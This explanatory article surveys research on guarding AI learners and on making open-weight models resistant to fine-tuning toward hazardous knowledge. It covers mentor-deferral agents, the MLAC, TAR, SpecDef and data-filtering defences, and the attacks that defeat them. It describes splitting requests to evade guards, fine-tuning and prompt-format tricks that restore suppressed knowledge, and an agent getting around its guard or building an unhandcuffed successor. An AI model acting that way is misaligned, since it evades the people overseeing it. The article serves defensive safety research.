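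### Handing control to a mentor

All the guards so far need someone to specify what is forbidden. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) try to avoid this by making an agent wary of anything new. Their agent is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

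Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of $-L$ is also possible, for some large $L$. After a long run of good rewards, it has much more to lose than to gain from a novel scheme. Whenever its expected future reward falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor, either a human or another AI policy, chooses the next action. If $L$ is 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving $-L$ from now on is enough for the mentor to take over.

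The agent's beliefs include environments that behave normally until some event $E$ occurs and then give $-L$ for ever. No amount of experience can rule such an environment out while $E$ has never happened. If a short program can recognise $E$, the environment is simple, so the agent gives it enough weight to matter. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

$$L \geq 2^{K(E) + c},$$

where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$ and $c$ is a constant, the agent's own optimising never causes $E$ before a mentor has caused it. This covers all sufficiently simple events at once, including those that no designer thought of.

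Each extra bit in the description of $E$ doubles the required $L$. An event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an $L$ above $10^{30}$, before counting the constant. A larger $L$ also makes the agent more conservative, and the proven upper bound on how often it defers to a mentor for safety grows in proportion to $L$.

To learn from its mentors, the agent also hands over control at random, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step.

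The guarantees for Safeguarded L2O and the shield hold for any learner, but this one depends on the agent, which uses its own estimate of its future reward to decide when to call a mentor. The proof assumes an ideal Bayesian agent, which no computer can run. A trained network that imitated it might be confident in a new situation where the ideal agent would be cautious, and then the mentor would not take over.

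Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent isn't computable, but suggest that neural networks might approximate it well enough. They also note that the agent can't tell good novelty from bad. It may be unable to achieve superhuman results that no mentor can achieve. The safety guarantee is only as good as the mentors, who may have to take over in situations they would never have got into themselves.

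### Harm that passes the guard

The correction test requires the learner's answer to change when the label changes. A guard could enforce this if it can rerun the learner, but not if it has access to only one answer. Whenever the test applies, the guard would run the learner as if the label were 0, then return that answer if the label is 0 and the opposite answer if it is 1. Every learner would then pass the test. With thousands of examples, though, the guard would have to compare the learner's answers on a vast number of altered datasets, and a designer would have to decide the right response to each alteration.

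For text, even defining the allowed set is hard. Nobody has a formula for harmless answers, so a guard for a language model usually has to rely on another trained model to classify them. The guard then guarantees only that this second model classified every answer as harmless, and that classification can be wrong.

Steps that are each allowed can also add up to harm. If a guard limits a drug pump to one unit per dose, ten doses in an hour could still be an overdose. The designer can fix this as the train's shield does, by including the running total in the state and checking that it stays safe. But this works only for quantities the designer thought to track. A person who splits a dangerous request into innocent questions across several conversations defeats any guard that checks each conversation separately.

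A proof about a model also doesn't guarantee the safety of a system that the model describes wrongly. The train's shield treats $\theta$ and $\varphi$ as constants and never loosens its bounds. If it has learned that the brakes achieve a deceleration of at least 0.8 metres per second squared, and ice on the rails then reduces this to 0.5, it will still calculate that the train can stop from 20 metres per second within 250 metres, when the train will actually need 400.

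Even a perfect guard restricts only what the learner does, not what it aims for. Braking is always allowed, so an agent that aimed to delay the trains could stop every train without triggering the shield. Similarly, if a learner's wrong objective always favors the largest possible output, a guard with the range 0 to 1 makes it output 1 every time. That may be acceptable if the designer chose a range in which every value is harmless, but then the safety comes entirely from the range.

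Such a learner would also have a reason to get around the guard, and could do so if its allowed actions include editing files or starting other programs. Ebtekar and Cohen raise a version of this problem for their own agent, which might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

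## Can a model be made unable to learn particular things?

A guard controls a model's outputs but not what it learns, and it works only while the developer runs the system. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose weights are public, can remove the guard and keep training the model. Developers of such models would therefore like weights that can't be trained to have certain skills, whatever the method. In the binary case, the constraint was that no dataset may lead the learner to "flip the input". Whether such weights exist depends on who chooses the training procedure and when they choose it.

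### The order of the quantifiers

Write $U(\theta, D)$ for the model that an update procedure $U$ produces from weights $\theta$ and data $D$, and $H$ for the set of models that have the harmful skill. For a given $U$, a developer might claim that some weights are safe with every dataset:

$$\exists\,\theta\ \ \forall D:\quad U(\theta, D) \notin H.$$

If $U$ is a single gradient step of known size, the theorem about MAML suggests that such weights often exist. In the binary example, one step can produce all 81 learners that never learn "flip the input". One of them still fits every example it sees. It learns "copy the input" when the example's label equals its input, "always 1" from $x = 0$, $y = 1$, and "always 0" from $x = 1$, $y = 0$.

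A much stronger claim is that one set of weights is safe with every procedure:

$$\exists\,\theta\ \ \forall U\ \ \forall D:\quad U(\theta, D) \notin H.$$

A model cannot be made unable to learn a harmful skill if its architecture can represent that skill. If $\theta$ are the model's weights and $\theta'$ are weights that have the skill, someone can reach $\theta'$ by adding $\theta' - \theta$ to $\theta$. Finding $\theta'$ may be hard, but an adversary can always discard $\theta$ and train the same architecture from scratch. The developer's choice of weights therefore can't make the skill harder to acquire than it would be by training from scratch.

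The earlier model with one adjustable weight shows the difference. With the contrary curve, it answers −1 after one step on the label 1, but someone who wants the answer 1 can train it on the label −1. The developer could choose a curve that returns to 0 at both weights one step can reach, so that a step on either label leaves the answer at 0, but this works only for that step size. Someone can also set the weight directly to any point where the curve equals 1. With a curve that never reaches 1, no update can produce that answer, but then the model can't give it for harmless purposes either.

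### Meta-learning in reverse

MAML looks for starting weights that let a model learn a new task in a few gradient steps. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), including MAML co-inventor Chelsea Finn, looked for starting weights from which a few gradient steps would fail on one chosen task. They called the method Meta-Learned Adversarial Censoring (MLAC).

They assume that the adversary tries a set $\mathcal{F}$ of adaptation procedures and keeps the best. With $n$ examples of the harmful task, the advantage of having the pretrained weights $\theta$ instead of random weights $\theta^r$ is

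$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta^r, D_n)\big),$$

where $M$ measures performance. If 20 examples took the pretrained model to 80% accuracy and a random one to 60%, the advantage would be 20 points. Blocking succeeds when it is zero or less, because the adversary might then as well start from scratch. Henderson and colleagues also defined the compute that an adversary saves, but they tested only the saving in data.

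The model has a shared body that turns text into features, and separate output layers, or heads, for the desired task and the harmful one. Each round of MLAC goes as follows:

1. The inner loop copies the body and the harmful-task head and trains the copy on the harmful task for $K$ steps, as an adversary would.
2. The outer loop measures the copy's loss on the harmful task after each step, $\ell^h_1, \dots, \ell^h_K$, and the original model's loss on the desired task, $\ell^d$.
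3. It adjusts the original body to reduce $\ell^d - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ell^h_k$, which favours a body that does well on the desired task and badly on the harmful one even after training.
4. It adjusts the simulated adversary's starting head and learning rate to reduce the harmful-task loss, so the adversary also improves.

With only two classes, a high loss can be misleading. A model that confidently gives the wrong answer every time has a very high loss, but reversing its answers solves the task, just as reversing the label did in the one-weight model. Henderson and colleagues therefore let the simulated adversary make the best linear adjustment to its outputs before measuring its loss.

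Their experiment used short professional biographies. The desired task was to identify the person's profession, and the harmful one was to identify their gender, which stood in for a government profiling its citizens. With the original text, even a random model learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from 10 examples, so pretraining gave almost no advantage that could be removed. The researchers replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their" to make gender harder to identify.

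They ran 50,000 steps of MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and then acted as the adversary, searching over 50 fine-tuning configurations and repeating the search six times. At every dataset size, the blocked model learned to identify gender about as badly as a randomly initialized one. An older method, which removes gender information from the features without simulating any training, had no apparent effect. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to block the real adversary, which took up to 1,000. The blocked model still learned to identify professions well. It did better than ordinary BERT-tiny, but MLAC had already trained it on that task.

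The experiment is a proof of concept. The developer has to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it, and the adversary used only ordinary fine-tuning.

### Scaling up to language models

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Its method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), first suppresses a body of knowledge, then meta-trains the model for 750 outer steps against simulated attacks that each fine-tune it for 64 steps. Calculating exactly how each starting weight affects the result of an attack may not be feasible at this size. TAR approximates this effect by treating the change the attack makes to the weights as a constant.

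Tamirisa and colleagues also changed the outer loop's loss. When they maximised the adversary's loss, it rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then fell back. They got better results by training the model so that, after an attack, its predictions on hazardous text would be spread as evenly as possible over all possible next tokens.

They tested the model on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks, on which guessing scores 25%. The attacks were up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. LLMU, an earlier method for suppressing knowledge, did best among the rival defences after the attacks:

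| Accuracy (%) | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| TAR, before attacks | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| TAR, average after attacks | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| LLMU, average after attacks | 61.3 | 44.3 | 41.3 |
| Other subjects, no defence | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| Other subjects, with TAR | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

The defence lowered the model's scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 points, a large loss. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that TAR's resistance varied against fine-tuning methods that train only a small number of added parameters.

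### Knowledge that was only hidden

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of the attacks on TAR with the original code, five times each with different random seeds. The original results fell within the range they observed, but the best run of each attack scored above 60% on the biology questions, close to the unprotected model's score.

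An average over attacks is a reasonable measure for a developer worried about accidents, but a determined adversary can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one of five would work is 83%.

Small changes to the training setup made the attacks even more reliable. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR worked largely by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable. Without any fine-tuning, changing only the format of the questions raised the score of TAR's first released model from about 25% to above 45%. A second version fixed this problem but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

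Fine-tuning TAR on text unrelated to biological weapons also restored most of its score on the hazardous questions. RepNoise is a defence that pushes a model's internal representations of harmful requests towards noise. After training on 100 harmless examples, a model defended this way largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions. If training on text that doesn't contain the knowledge restores it, the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

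### Slowing down all learning

Some of these defences can be seen as attempts to slow gradient descent. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. When the loss is more curved, gradient descent has to take smaller steps to avoid diverging.

The earlier model $\hat y = abx$ shows how a developer could use this. With $a \approx 3.16$ and $b = 0$, one gradient step took the slope to its true value of 2. Raising $a$ to 1,000 leaves the initial predictions unchanged, but one gradient step on $b$ at the same learning rate then takes the slope to 200,000.

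SpecDef, a method from Rosati and colleagues, does something similar in a large network. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. When the researchers used a multiplier of 10,000 on Llama 3.1 8B, training to restore suppressed biology knowledge diverged at every learning rate they tried. In separate tests with multipliers from 1,000 to a billion, scores on general benchmarks changed by at most about one point.

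But SpecDef slows harmless learning too, so it doesn't stop a model from learning particular things. It also gives little protection against an informed adversary. Rosati and colleagues prove that an adversary can reduce the inflated singular value to its $k$-th root by training a network $k$ times as large. A value of 10,000 would fall to 10 in a network four times as large. They argue that this limit applies to a broad class of defences that work by slowing convergence, and that stronger protection will need a different mechanism.

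### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can instead keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version ran some of the flagged documents through a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

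The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The best earlier defences had failed after at most a tenth as much fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't give the filtered models the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. These results are consistent with filtering leaving the knowledge out and circuit breaking only blocking access to it.

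O'Brien and colleagues also tried mixing deliberately incorrect biology into the training data, but this often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the false documents still made the models more familiar with biology and better at guessing.

The protection may not last as long as the headline figure of 10,000 steps suggests. Rosati and colleagues also attacked the strictly filtered model, and in their fastest setting it reached 60% on the biology questions after about 126 steps. In the same setting, TAR took about 66 steps and an unprotected Llama model about 10. Their tests are not directly comparable with those of O'Brien and colleagues, who found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set of biology questions and so removed questions that other models could guess without reading them. Rosati and colleagues reported scores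 on the ordinary benchmark, where some of the improvement may have come from better guessing.

The attack by O'Brien and colleagues used only about 1/1,800 as many tokens as pretraining, so it gives little information about an adversary who could use 1% as many.

Filtering pretraining data may work better in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford on language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance in the unwanted domain more as models grew. The paper leaves open whether this also holds for models trained on biological sequences.

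Filtering can also be combined with blocking. *DETER* (2026) describes a pretraining method that filters out most text on a topic and uses a separate set of texts on that topic to push the weights away from learning it. The combination made medicine, a stand-in for a hazardous subject, harder to learn later in models with up to about a billion parameters. Blocking without filtering, tested at only one model size, also made later learning harder but did more damage to general performance. Without the filter, ordinary training teaches the topic while blocking pushes the weights away from it.

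Some skills are hard to filter out of training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of hacking, which overlaps closely with defending computers against hackers. Models can also infer general knowledge from scattered pieces of training data, so they might learn a harmful skill that no single document teaches. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) says that filtering is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses, but that it is still safer than the weak safeguards developers can add after training. A developer that keeps its weights private could offer a filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to trusted users.

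### Learning from the prompt

An adversary can put the data $D$ in the prompt instead of changing $\theta$. This is also an update procedure, but a defence against gradient steps may have no effect on it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested models with 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so the two defences complemented each other. But no defence they tested, alone or combined, held up when a model was fine-tuned and then questioned with the abstract in the prompt.

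So there is direct evidence that learning from the prompt can get around a defence that withstands fine-tuning. But the models learned only a modest amount. The answer was in the abstract, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a text could read it without the model's help. Learning a whole skill from a long prompt would be a harder test for a filtered model. A window of 256,000 tokens holds less than a thousandth of the text used in their fine-tuning attack, which may not be enough for knowledge spread over a whole field.

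Other attacks without fine-tuning use knowledge the model already has. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that such attacks raised the rate of harmful answers from protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the case. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning only partly measures resistance to tampering, since a person who runs the model can change its prompts or internal representations with much less effort. These attacks are a problem for defences that hide knowledge, but they can't retrieve knowledge the model never had.

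### What a guarantee would have to specify

A useful guarantee lies between the two claims about quantifiers. It covers a stated set of procedures $\mathcal{U}$ and datasets $\mathcal{D}$, a budget $B$ and a measure of harm:

$$\text{harm}\big(U(\theta, D)\big) \leq h \quad \text{for all } U \in \mathcal{U} \text{ and } D \in \mathcal{D} \text{ with total cost at most } B.$$

Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover longer attacks or better tools.

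*Gradient Immunity* (2026) is unusually open about its conditions. The provider protects a small part of the weights, for example by encrypting it, and lets users train the rest. The claim excludes attacks that remove, bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected part. These conditions do restrict $\mathcal{U}$, but the claim then depends on whether the protection holds. Protecting some weights doesn't by itself limit what the others can learn, since the fixed universal transformers described earlier could run any learner in their class with changes only to the embedding.

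The studies differ on all four parts of the guarantee:

| Study | Procedures | Data | Budget | Measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | Fine-tuning, best of 50 configurations | Small sets of labelled biographies | Up to 1,000 steps | Accuracy at identifying gender |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | Up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning | Mainly text on the hazardous subject | Usually 500 steps | Multiple-choice accuracy |
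| O'Brien and colleagues | Fine-tuning of all weights or a low-rank change | 305 million tokens | About 17 hours on two GPUs | Accuracy on questions with and without listed options |
| *Gradient Immunity* | Changes to the unprotected weights only | About 100 harmful examples | One GPU | Share of answers judged harmful |

For the first three studies, these conditions are only the ones the researchers tested. The researchers didn't prove that the defence holds for every procedure within those conditions, and the experience with TAR shows how much a new random seed can change the result.

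The measure of harm matters as much as the budget. WMDP tests whether a model knows certain facts, not whether it can help someone carry out an attack. A model that scores no better than chance could still help with planning if its user supplied the facts.

Computation also gets cheaper over time, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. If the price of computation halved every two years, an attack that costs \$1 million today would cost \$250,000 in four years. The guarantee would still be true as stated, but many more people could afford to exceed its budget.
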